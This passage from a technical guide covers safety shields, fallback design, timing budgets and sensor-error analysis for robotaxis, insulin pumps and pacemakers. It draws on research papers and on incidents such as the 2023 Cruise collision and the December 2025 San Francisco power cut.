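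A fail-safe trajectory is also fairly demanding, because a single path has to be safe whatever other road users do. A safety game needs only a strategy, which can react to their behavior. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022), which cites the article by Pek and colleagues, favors a strategy in its subtitle, *No Need For A Trajectory If You Have A Strategy*. A strategy allows less cautious driving, but it is harder to compute and check.

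#### Repairing a trajectory

Lin and colleagues combine reachability analysis with logical solving so that a car can keep most of its original plan when part of it would break a traffic rule. Their solver treats each part of a rule as true or false and searches for a combination of these values that satisfies the whole rule. Reachability analysis then tests whether the car can drive in a way that produces that combination. If it can't, the solver excludes the combination and tries another.

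In one example, a car will run a stop line in 3 seconds. The solver's first proposed repair would require changing the past, so no manoeuvre can achieve it. The second is to keep the line in front of the car, and according to the analysis, braking after 2.4 seconds is enough to do this. Across 150 recorded scenarios, the method repaired 98.9% of stop-line violations and 98.5% of cases that broke distance and speed rules together. It repaired 75.0% of violations of the rule on giving way at intersections, compared with about 33% for the two methods that planned a whole new path.

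Some of the failures were unavoidable because the recording began when no legal path remained, and others occurred because the approximations were too coarse. The method found no repair for a quarter of the priority violations, and Lin and colleagues say that a fail-safe mechanism is essential in such cases. A developer using this method for an urban robotaxi can expect the fallback to activate often at junctions.

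#### Checking that a safe action always exists

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) deals with states in which no action satisfies every rule. Before deployment, the method checks that the shield has a safe action in every state. During operation, the shield replaces an unsafe proposed action with the nearest safe one. This suits steering angles and insulin doses better than choosing from a short list. The method assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, so it does not directly cover a patient whose response to insulin varies.

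A formula can also pass the check without expressing the rule. In an illustration that Kim and colleagues call highly simplified, a robot on a line must never go below position zero. Their formula forbids the robot from moving more than 1 unit left when its position is below 1, so a robot at 0.5 may move 0.8 left, to −0.3. The formula passes the check because the robot can always satisfy it by standing still. The correct condition is that the position plus the movement must not be negative.

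### Computing the shield while the system runs

The running time of the safety-game algorithm grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows very quickly as road users are added. If each pedestrian has 100 possible positions and 5 possible velocities, three pedestrians give 125 million combinations before any cars are added. A developer can simplify the model, which usually makes the shield more cautious, or compute only the part that the system is about to need.

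Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) take the latter approach in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They observe that many controllers have nothing to decide most of the time. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until it reaches the end. While the robot is moving, the shield calculates the risk of each action it could take there, accounting for every move others might make in the meantime. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the actions that are too risky.

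Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They give no maximum computing time, so the robot may reach its next decision before the analysis finishes, and it must then be able to wait. They recommend the method where the time between decisions is, on average, longer than the analysis takes, but an assessor needs to know about the slowest case. The analysis also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the robot can still end up in a state where every action is dangerous. The shield then permits the least risky action, however risky it is, because its threshold is relative to the best option available.

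An insulin pump suits this method much better than a robotaxi does. The pump has about five minutes between doses, and if the analysis is late it can skip one dose or deliver a preset amount. A robotaxi could run the analysis between junctions to decide whether to turn left, but it would not have time to do so when deciding whether to brake for a child. On a research server, Lin and colleagues' repairs took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96% took less than 200. A car at 10 m/s travels 2 metres in 200 milliseconds. When they ran the method on a real car, it waited at the stop line for about 5 seconds instead of the required 3, because the sensor software was using too much of the computer's capacity. The same delay before braking would be dangerous.

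Könighofer and colleagues also trained controllers to play a two-player version of the video game Snake. Shielding improved performance during training, but in most experiments, controllers trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than controllers that had never had one. The shielded controllers had experienced fewer consequences of their own mistakes. This is a reason to keep the shield on after training. If a manufacturer trains a controller behind a shield, the safety case should not assume that the controller will be reasonably safe when the shield fails.

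### What an assessor should receive

The developer should give the assessor a runnable environment model and a statement of the theorem in words. For the crossing, the theorem might read: "If the system starts in the safe set, the front of the car does not pass the line while the crossing is occupied, for every sequence of proposals from the base controller and every response in the model." The statement of a probabilistic theorem should also include the limit on risk, the period it covers and any discounting.

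The package also needs the list of assumptions. Even the small crossing example has six:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Braking removes at least 5 m/s every second | The car needs a longer distance than the shield allows | Brake tests on the slipperiest permitted surface |
| The brakes respond in the same step as the command | The car can stop 10 metres past the line | Measured delay between command and braking |
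| The car is in the safe set when the shield takes over | The induction has no starting point | A check at switch-on and after every restart |
| The car is never closer to the line than the state estimate indicates | The shield brakes too late | Measured position errors |
| The shield knows about a pedestrian while the car can still stop | The shield brakes too late | Detection tests; data on how people step out |
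| The shield finishes every check within its step | An unchecked command may reach the brakes | Timing analysis |

A pump's list would include the strongest effect one unit of insulin can have, the longest time it can act, the largest sensor error, and the assumption that the patient takes no insulin that the shield has no record of.

Kim and colleagues write their specifications in the form "if these assumptions hold, the system gives these guarantees". If the assumptions contradict each other, they can never all hold, so the formula is true of any system, including a dangerous one. The developer should therefore supply at least one recorded drive, or one patient's data, in which every assumption holds. This check would immediately expose a typing error that sets a pedestrian's minimum speed above the maximum.

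The assessor also needs a reason to trust the tool that computed the shield. One option is to verify the tool itself. Lin and colleagues cite a formally verified motion planner and a traffic-rule monitor written in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Such verification is slow and expensive, and the developer may have to repeat part of it whenever the tool changes.

Checking a safe set usually takes less computation than finding one, because it needs a single pass instead of repeated passes. A small, separate program confirms that no state in the set breaks a rule, that the shield allows at least one action in each state, and that every allowed action stays within the set for every response. If a faulty tool had included the state where the car is at the line and doing 10 m/s, the checker would find that braking takes the car 5 metres too far. The checker must read the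 original rules and model, since the tool may have translated them wrongly. For a probabilistic shield, it should also confirm that the tool never underestimates a risk, because even a small underestimate lets through actions above the threshold. ISO 26262 supports this approach, since it requires less evidence about a software tool when other steps are very likely to catch the tool's errors.

Finally, people have to be able to read the shield. Most shields are lookup tables with far more rows than anyone will inspect. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns them into decision trees made of yes-or-no questions. One tree sorts states by whether all, some or none of the actions are acceptably safe. A further tree for each group explains which actions the shield allows. If someone asks why the shield blocked an action, the method produces a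 diagram of what could have followed, such as a car that holds its speed and then cannot avoid the obstacle even by braking.

The trees are much smaller than the table. For a simulated motorway with two lanes and variable speed, the table had 3,553 entries, while the main tree had 9 nodes and the trees for individual groups averaged 33. With three lanes, the table grew to 232,216 entries, the main tree to 57 nodes and the group trees to an average of about 45. The trees that sort the states are exact, so a reviewer is not reading an approximation of the shield. But keeping them small depends on well-chosen questions, which a person may have to supply. For example, "How far away is the nearest car?" makes a much smaller tree than a long series of questions about coordinates.

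Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees but have not yet tested whether people understand them. The crossing example still shows how the trees can help an assessor. Someone who has never solved a safety game can read the rule that a car doing 10 m/s (36 km/h) "may wait until 5 metres before the line to brake", and a driving instructor would know at once that the model behind the rule is wrong.

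## Choosing the fallback and keeping the shield independent

A shield's proof holds only if the shield has at least one safe action in every state of the safe set. For a car approaching a crossing, that action is braking, and once the car has stopped, it can stay stopped indefinitely. A stationary car counts as safe in the proof because the model includes no lorry close behind, no tram tracks under the wheels and no fire engine trying to get past. Likewise, a dose of zero counts as safe for an insulin pump because the shield's only rule is to prevent low glucose.

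The same actions usually serve as the fallback when a part breaks or something happens that the model excludes. In either case the proof no longer applies, so the developer needs separate evidence that the fallback is safe. The fallback should also depend on as few working parts as possible, because at least one part may have just failed.

### Stopping, pulling over or continuing slowly

A car in trouble can brake in its lane, pull over, or carry on slowly to a better place. The options that cause less disruption need more of the car to work:

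| Fallback | What must still work | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in lane | Brakes | A vehicle is close behind, or the car stops in a junction or tunnel |
| Slow gently and steer clear of junctions | Brakes, steering, some view ahead | Something is in the way |
| Pull over | Steering, side sensors, usually a map | A cyclist is alongside, or a person is under the car |
| Continue slowly | Nearly everything | The fault gets worse on the way |

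Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, ranked its fallbacks in much this way. Cruise (2024) listed five degraded states in a filing with California's utilities regulator. A car with a minor fault finished its shift, and one with a tolerable fault in a safety system completed its trip under stricter limits and returned for repair. A more serious fault made the car pull over. If the main driving system partly failed, a backup system slowed the car gradually and steered it away from places such as junctions. After a total failure, the car braked quickly to a stop in its lane.

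This ranking considers only what the car can still do, but the right fallback also depends on the traffic around it. Suppose a van is 10 metres behind a robotaxi and both are doing 14 m/s (50 km/h). If the robotaxi brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in about 20 metres. The van's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 5 m/s², so the van needs about 41 metres to stop and has only 30. If the robotaxi brakes at 2 m/s² instead, it takes 49 metres to stop, which gives the van 59 metres. The robotaxi should therefore brake hard for a pedestrian ahead but gently if its computer fails on a clear road. If its front sensors have failed, it may not be able to tell whether the road is clear, so the developer has to decide in advance which collision to risk.

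### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated for Cruise, found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed.

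The software chose its response partly by working out where the impact had been. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors it used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which required the robotaxi to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it set off again and reached 12 km/h.

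A camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software never tracked them. The robotaxi stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. After 5.8 seconds the mismatch put the car in a degraded state that required an immediate stop, and it came to rest 3 seconds later.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the new version would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the agency's investigation after Cruise ceased operations.

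The fallback relied on the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. A developer can look for this weakness by listing every situation that fits the sensor data and asking what each fallback would do in it. Staying put blocks a lane for a while if the impact really was from the side, but moving may kill someone who is under the car. The car should therefore stay put unless a separate sensor confirms that nobody is underneath. The wheel-speed check shows that even a crude measurement can be useful evidence when the main perception system is wrong.

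### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Stopping in place has its own hazards, and they grow when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

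Waymo's own data show 1,593 stoppages during the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had only about 800 vehicles in the Bay Area. If so, SFCTA's description cannot be right, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

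People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

Stopping to ask for help is a reasonable fallback for one car, because an operator is usually free. Waymo told a city hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. If 700 cars asked for help at the same moment and each request took a minute, the last cars would wait ten minutes for an answer. The mobile network also failed in places, and a car without a connection cannot ask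 for help.

A proof about a single car would not have revealed this problem. The developer also has to identify events that could trigger the fallback across a whole fleet, and any resources the cars would then have to share, such as operators, network capacity or kerb space. Limiting how long each car waits for an answer helps. For example, a car that gets no answer within 10 seconds could treat the junction as a four-way stop, or pull over before it if its sensors can't confirm a safe gap. The car must be able to do either without a network connection.

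In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the autonomous-vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. This seems reasonable, since an earthquake could disable traffic signals and phone masts and block roads at the same time. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition (an older name for the mitigated risk condition in the UN rules) to include a minimum standard. Without one, a developer might say that a car stranded in a junction had completed its fallback.

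Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, which addresses only one trigger. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor then called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

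### Fallbacks for insulin pumps

An insulin pump can suspend delivery, return to the preset basal rate, or alert the user. The basal rate is the steady background dose that balances the glucose the liver releases. Of the three options, suspension protects best against low glucose. Suppose a patient's basal rate is 1 unit an hour and each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL. Her glucose is 90 mg/dL and one unit from an earlier dose has yet to act, so the forecast is 50. Returning to the basal rate leaves that forecast unchanged. Suspending delivery for half an hour raises it to 70, although the effect takes time and she may also need sugar.

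A long suspension is dangerous. Pumps normally use only fast-acting insulin, so the patient has no long-acting dose in reserve. Ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, can start to build up within a few hours. Ketoacidosis can follow within several more hours, sometimes only four to six hours after delivery stops, and illness can make it develop faster. Pumps that suspend delivery automatically therefore tend to limit the suspension, often to about two hours. For this patient, two hours without insulin would eventually raise her glucose by about 80 mg/dL.

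The preset basal rate is a better fallback when the pump has lost its sensor and nothing suggests her glucose will go low. But if the preset rate is 0.3 units an hour too high, it lowers her glucose by 12 mg/dL an hour and takes her from 120 to 70 in just over four hours, probably while she is asleep. The automatic controller may have hidden this error for months by correcting for it. The manufacturer should compare the preset rate with what the controller actually delivers, and ask the patient or clinician to review it when the two diverge.

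An alert changes nothing until somebody responds, but it is the only fallback that works when a blocked tube stops the pump from delivering insulin. A sensible design uses all three fallbacks. After losing its sensor, the pump would check how much insulin has yet to act and suspend delivery for a limited time if the last glucose forecast was low. It would then return to the basal rate and sound an alarm that gets louder until someone acknowledges it.

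### Fixed-rate pacing

A pacemaker cannot simply stop, so its usual fallback is fixed-rate pacing, in which it sends pulses at a constant rate and ignores what it senses. This helps when electrical noise, such as that from surgical equipment, makes sensing unreliable. Otherwise, the pacemaker could detect the noise as heartbeats and withhold pulses the patient needs.

Fixed-rate pacing is riskier when the heart also beats naturally. Suppose the heart beats 75 times a minute and the pacemaker sends 70 pulses a minute. The natural beats are 800 milliseconds apart and the pulses 857, so each pulse arrives 57 milliseconds later in the heart's cycle than the one before. If the pulses don't disturb the natural rhythm, they move through the whole cycle about every 12 seconds. The cycle includes a short period when the ventricles are recovering from a beat, and a pulse then can, in rare cases, trigger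 ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment. The danger is greater if the heart muscle is short of oxygen.

The fallback may break a rule that the shield normally enforces. For example, a pacemaker that paces at a fixed rate regardless of natural beats cannot keep its pulses a minimum time away from those beats. The specification should identify the rules that fixed-rate pacing suspends, and a clinician should decide which patients can safely have it and for how long.

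### Keeping faults from reaching the shield

The independence that Sha and ISO 26262 both require starts with freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in one component cannot cause another to fail. A faulty controller could overwrite the shield's memory, take up its processor time or flood the network that carries its commands. A separate processor with its own memory prevents the first two problems but adds cost and another connection that can break.

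The cheaper option is a partition, which is a protected area of memory and reserved time on a shared processor. The developer must then verify the software that enforces the partition as thoroughly as the shield itself. Even with a partition, a busy neural network can slow the shield down without touching its data, because programs on different cores of the same chip often share memory.

Full independence also requires protection against common causes, which are single events that make both components fail. Suppose that in any given hour there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the controller proposes something dangerous and a 1 in 100,000 chance that the shield is not working. If these failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. But if a fault in a shared power supply has a 1 in a million chance per hour of causing both, it is 100 times as likely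 as two independent failures in the same hour, and improving either component does not reduce that risk.

Shared sensors are harder to deal with than shared power. A developer can give the shield its own battery, but if the controller and the shield both depend on one camera, they will both miss a pedestrian that the camera misses. Shared maps, clocks, cooling and software libraries can also cause both to fail together. The assessor should ask for a list of everything the two components share, with an argument for why sharing each item is acceptable.

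The brakes should accept driving commands only if the shield has approved them, and should have enough reserve power to finish a stop after the main supply fails.

### A timing budget from sensor to brakes

The robotaxi's proof assumes that its brakes take effect no more than half a second after a hazard appears. At 14 m/s the car travels 1.4 metres in every 100 milliseconds of that delay. A budget divides the half-second among the parts of the system:

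| Step | Longest time allowed | Distance at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next sensor frame | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Detect and track the pedestrian | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Check the action in the shield | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| Send the command to the brakes | 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| Build up full brake force | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| **Total** | **500 ms** | **7.0 m** |

Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 19.6 metres, so the car needs 26.6 metres in all. If tracking takes 200 milliseconds longer than the budget allows, a car that should have stopped at the crossing enters it at about 19 km/h. Some tracking software waits for two or three frames before it confirms an object, and at ten frames a second each extra frame adds 100 milliseconds.

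Every figure in the budget must be a maximum. For software, this is the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on a particular processor. Testing alone cannot establish it, because the tests may never include the slowest combination of inputs. Analysis tools can calculate an upper limit from the program and a model of the processor. These tools work well on a shield that looks up actions in a table, but much less well on one that searches for a new path.

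The Cruise collision shows how little time a shield can have to act. The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment at which a braking request could have prevented contact, given the delay in the brakes. That left no time for sensing and computing. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact. A shield that reacted only once she was in the lane could have made the impact less severe but could not have prevented it.

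A watchdog is a timer that starts the fallback unless the shield resets it at regular intervals, so it covers the case in which the shield stops working altogether. The watchdog needs its own clock, and the shield should reset it only after completing a check, since the rest of the processor can keep running normally after a program crashes. The timer's interval also counts toward the budget. If the shield fails just as a pedestrian appears and the watchdog takes 100 milliseconds to react, the car travels another 1.4 metres. A watchdog detects a missing or late answer, but not a wrong answer that arrives on time.

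### Testing with deliberate faults

The developer can test these arguments by injecting faults, which means causing failures on purpose and recording what the system does. ISO 26262 recommends this method. A useful set of tests would include the following:

| Fault to inject | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Stop the shield's processor while driving | The watchdog starts the fallback within its time limit |
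| Repeat an old camera frame with a new time stamp | The system detects the frozen image and starts the fallback |
| Overload the base controller's processor | The shield still meets every deadline |
| Cut the main power during an emergency stop | The car finishes stopping on reserve power |
| Block the lidar's view just after a collision | The car stays where it is |
| Disconnect a pump's sensor just after a large dose | The pump allows for that dose before it resumes basal insulin |
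| Cut the network for every car in a simulated city | No car waits in a junction for an answer |

The timing of each fault matters as much as its type. Stopping the processor while the car is parked tests very little. The developer should inject the same fault when the car is at the edge of the safe set, and again after the fallback has begun. The developer should run dangerous tests in a simulator or on a bench, but repeat some on the finished hardware, because a simulated power supply may recover faster than a real one.

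### The aviation standard

Aviation already has a standard for this kind of architecture. ASTM International published F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and widened it to aircraft in general in 2021. Its term for this approach is run-time assurance. As in Sha's Simplex architecture, a switch passes control from a complex function to a simpler recovery function when a safety monitor detects the aircraft approaching a limit. An input manager checks the data that these parts receive.

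Much of this applies directly to cars and medical devices, which may also need several recovery functions for different hazards and an order of priority among them. A road or device authority does not have to accept compliance with F3269 as evidence, but the standard provides a tested way to divide the design and name its parts.

The recovery function is harder to carry over. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, a well-known example of the approach, rolls an F-16 upright and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. The manoeuvre works because there is usually empty air above the aircraft. A robotaxi in a busy street may have no empty space in any direction, and a pump cannot take back the insulin it has already delivered.

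## Showing that the sensors and the model support the proof

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the crossing and the robotaxi's perception software does not report her. The state estimate shows an empty crossing, so the shield lets the base controller hold its speed, and the car hits her. As on the wet road, the proof is correct but an assumption has failed, here that the state estimate includes everyone on the crossing. The developer therefore has to show how often and by how much the estimate is wrong, and whether the environment model allows for what people and their bodies actually do.

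### Missed, late and misplaced pedestrians

A shield can allow for some errors by acting earlier. At 40 km/h the robotaxi needs 18 metres to stop. If its software may place the crossing 1 metre too far away and report a speed 0.5 m/s too low, the shield has to start braking a little more than 20 metres before the line. The shield can also allow for delay. If a position is 250 milliseconds old when it reaches the shield, the car has since travelled 2.8 metres, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s could be up to 0.4 metres from where the sensors saw her. The shield can correct the car's position and treat the pedestrian as a circle with that radius.

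No margin covers a pedestrian whom the software never reports. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a neural network called YOLOv12 to detect road users and counted how many of the people in a set of validation images it found:

| Conditions | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

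A moving car does better than this because it sees the same person in many frames. If the network had an independent 65% chance of detecting a pedestrian in each frame, it would miss them five times in a row only 0.5% of the time. But a dark coat against a dark hedge is hard to see in every frame, so the real figure is probably higher. The safety case instead needs a measurement of how often the software first reports a pedestrian when the car is already too close to stop.

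Detection in fog also has little effect on the overall figure, because so few of the images are foggy. The images include only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, so the true detection rate in those conditions could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. The developer can collect more data in fog or keep the car off the road in those conditions.

### Pedestrians hidden from view

Even a perfect detector would miss a child hidden behind a parked van. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes shields that keep a list of every state consistent with the observations so far. After each action, the shield replaces each state on the list with all the states that could follow it, then deletes those that contradict the new observation. It allows an action only if, for every possible next observation, at least one strategy will follow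 the rules from every state on the updated list.

With the van, the list contains one state with nobody behind the van and another with a child about to step out. The shield blocks the car from holding its speed because that is safe only in the first state. The car slows down until it could stop in time for a child, or until its sensors can see past the van and the software deletes the second state.

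This method needs no probabilities, but like other shields it needs a model that allows for everything that can really happen. Carr and colleagues' theorems also assume that the sensors are described correctly, which is difficult to ensure when a detector can make mistakes. If the model assumes that the detector never misses anyone, a single empty frame removes the pedestrian from the list. Allowing for a miss in any frame means that no number of empty frames can remove her, so the car never crosses.

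The developer has to choose something in between. For example, the model could include the assumption that the software never misses a visible pedestrian within 25 metres for five frames in a row. The developer can test this assumption.

Carr and colleagues also tested learning controllers that had the list of possible states but no shield. These controllers still made unsafe choices, because the list describes only what may be true now, not what could happen later.

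An early test in simulated city traffic dates from 2024. Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, generated random street layouts in which buildings hid parts of the junctions. Each layout had 30 to 120 other cars and 30 to 120 pedestrians. The controlled car assumed that a stationary vehicle was waiting at the edge of the nearest hidden area, and the shield braked at 7 m/s² when the car was about to fail to give way. The evaluation covered 1,000 episodes. The paper gives collisions divided by average speed, and multiplying by the speeds gives these approximate totals:

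| Driver | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules based on time to collision, no shield | 121 |
| Similar rules, adapted for junctions with a blocked view | 51 |
| Shield, with a driver that simply accelerates to 50 km/h | 3 |
| Shield, with a standard car-following rule | 2 |
| Shield, with a controller trained on large road networks | 2 |
| Shield, with a controller trained on one small network | 1 |

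Most of the improvement seems to come from the shield and its assumption about hidden traffic, since even a driver programmed only to accelerate had just three collisions. Haritz and colleagues report that their best controller had about half the collision rate of the other learned one, but that means one collision instead of two.

The assumption that hidden vehicles are stationary is too weak for a real city. A car that starts from rest 10 metres from the point of conflict and accelerates at 3 m/s² arrives after 2.6 seconds, but one already moving at 10 m/s arrives after 1 second. The simulation also gave the software correct speeds and distances, which Haritz and colleagues acknowledge would take considerable effort to obtain on a real road.

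### A separate detector for the shield

The shield can protect a pedestrian whom the main software misses only if it has another way to detect her. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a separate safety layer searches lidar data with a conventional geometric algorithm. The algorithm provably finds any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings.

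Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm then detects an obstacle 0.6 metres high from 20 metres away, so a car with the robotaxi's brakes could safely travel at up to 43 km/h. It detects a person lying in the road, 0.3 metres high, only from within 5 metres, which limits the car to 18 km/h. The developer has to decide which of these obstacles the speed limit must allow for.

The safety layer in Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may stop the car for a nearby object that isn't in the way. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the lane markings the neural network detects. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

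Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards, including ISO 26262, prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning outputs. They argue that an output is acceptable if it comes from a function independent of the obstacle detector. This excludes outputs that feed into the detector, because one fault could then disable both the detector and its backup, and outputs computed from the detector's results, because these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

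Under these conditions, they prove that the car stays safe when obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. When both fail, however, the risk is higher with Synergistic Simplex than with Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a crash 10% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. The chance of a crash when both fail is then 55% with no safety layer, 10% with Perception Simplex and 32.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

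The definition of independence is weak because two functions can count as independent even when they use the same camera. In the test vehicle, a single neural network detected both lanes and obstacles, and low sun could easily make it miss a lane marking and a pedestrian at the same moment. An assessor should ask for measurements of how often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together.

Bansal and colleagues ran small tests in simulation. They placed a stationary obstacle on a road without traffic and made the neural network drive as if the road were empty. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without protection and in none with either safety design. When the obstacle was beside the lane, the car never hit it, but it completed the route in only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex, compared with seven with Synergistic Simplex.

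The design also lets the safety layer request a new plan before it overrides the old one. In a separate simulator, this allowed the car to complete 29 of 39 runs, but no test combined both features.

The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian walking across the road. A robotaxi developer could still use the separate detector as extra protection, such as when someone has fallen in front of the car, but would need another argument that the car is safe around pedestrians who are crossing.

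### Errors in glucose sensors

A continuous glucose sensor measures glucose in the fluid around the cells, and its readings may lag up to 15 minutes behind a finger-stick test, according to WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). If a patient's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a 15-minute delay makes the reading 30 mg/dL too high. The faster her glucose falls towards a low, the larger this error becomes. A fixed safety margin of 30 mg/dL would withhold insulin unnecessarily for most of the day, so it makes more sense to increase the margin when glucose is falling.

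One accuracy criterion in the American rule for integrated sensors, 21 CFR 862.1355, requires the manufacturer to show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of adult readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of the blood value (text reproduced by Innolitics, 2022). A sensor could meet this criterion and still be off by more than 15 mg/dL in one low reading in seven. If a shield's proof assumes a maximum error of 15 mg/dL, the sensor's clearance does not establish that assumption.

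The shield makes most of its decisions at higher readings, where the criteria are looser. Between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the rule requires more than 70% of readings to be within 15%. At a reading of 180, an error of 15% is 27 mg/dL. If the patient's glucose is really 153, the permitted 1.75 units and the earlier unit would lower it to 43 mg/dL instead of 70. The shield would have to cut the dose to about 1.1 units to allow for this error, and almost 30% of readings could still have larger errors.

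Sensors can also read too low. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that a fault on one production line might cause some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors to do this. The action covered about 3 million sensors in the United States. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault, none of the deaths in the United States. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and the same seven deaths as of 7 January 2026, and warns that false low readings can lead patients to skip insulin or eat too much carbohydrate. According to a repost of the FDA text, the notice also includes instructions for people who use the sensors with a connected insulin device.

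As in the earlier example of a failing sensor, a shield against low glucose would respond to a low reading by withholding insulin. If the sensor stays at 65 mg/dL while the patient's glucose is 150, and the pump has no time limit on suspension, four hours without basal insulin would raise her glucose to about 310 mg/dL. She may also eat sugar because the display shows 65. Her glucose still stays above 70 throughout, as the theorem guarantees, because the proof requires only a limit on how far the sensor can read too high. The hazard analysis has to supply a limit on how far it can read too low.

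The pump can detect some of these faults by comparing readings with its model's predictions. For example, suspending insulin for two hours should raise this patient's glucose by about 80 mg/dL. If the sensor still reads 65 mg/dL long afterward, either the sensor is wrong or something else, such as exercise, is lowering her glucose. The pump should then request a finger-stick test.

Mistaken suspensions have already harmed many patients. Some Tandem Mobi pumps detected blockages that did not exist and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged an alarm and resumed therapy. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). A shield that acted on a falsely low glucose reading, rather than a false blockage, would interrupt insulin in much the same way.

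### Setting error margins from past data

Conformal prediction calculates an error margin from past forecasts. A developer might take 99 glucose forecasts with known outcomes, record how far the actual glucose fell below each forecast, and sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest. Suppose the 95th is 22 mg/dL. If the next case comes from the same source as the other 99, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 22 mg/dL. To keep glucose at or above 70 mg/dL with that probability, the shield should require a forecast of at least 92 mg/dL.

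Safety margins based on past errors work for any forecaster, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses them in an insulin controller. The controller predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes with a neural ordinary differential equation (NeuralODE), a network that learns how fast a system changes and adds up the changes over time. A safety gate then applies the margins to check that the predicted level is high enough and isn't falling too fast. If a dose fails, the gate searches for the largest smaller dose that passes and gives no insulin if it finds none.

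In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, virtual adults spent an average of 83.75% of the time in range, according to the paper's results table, although its abstract gives 87.9%. They spent 8.83% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 21.76% under a conventional controller. This is a large improvement, but 8.83% is still about two hours a day, and clinicians usually aim for less than 4%.

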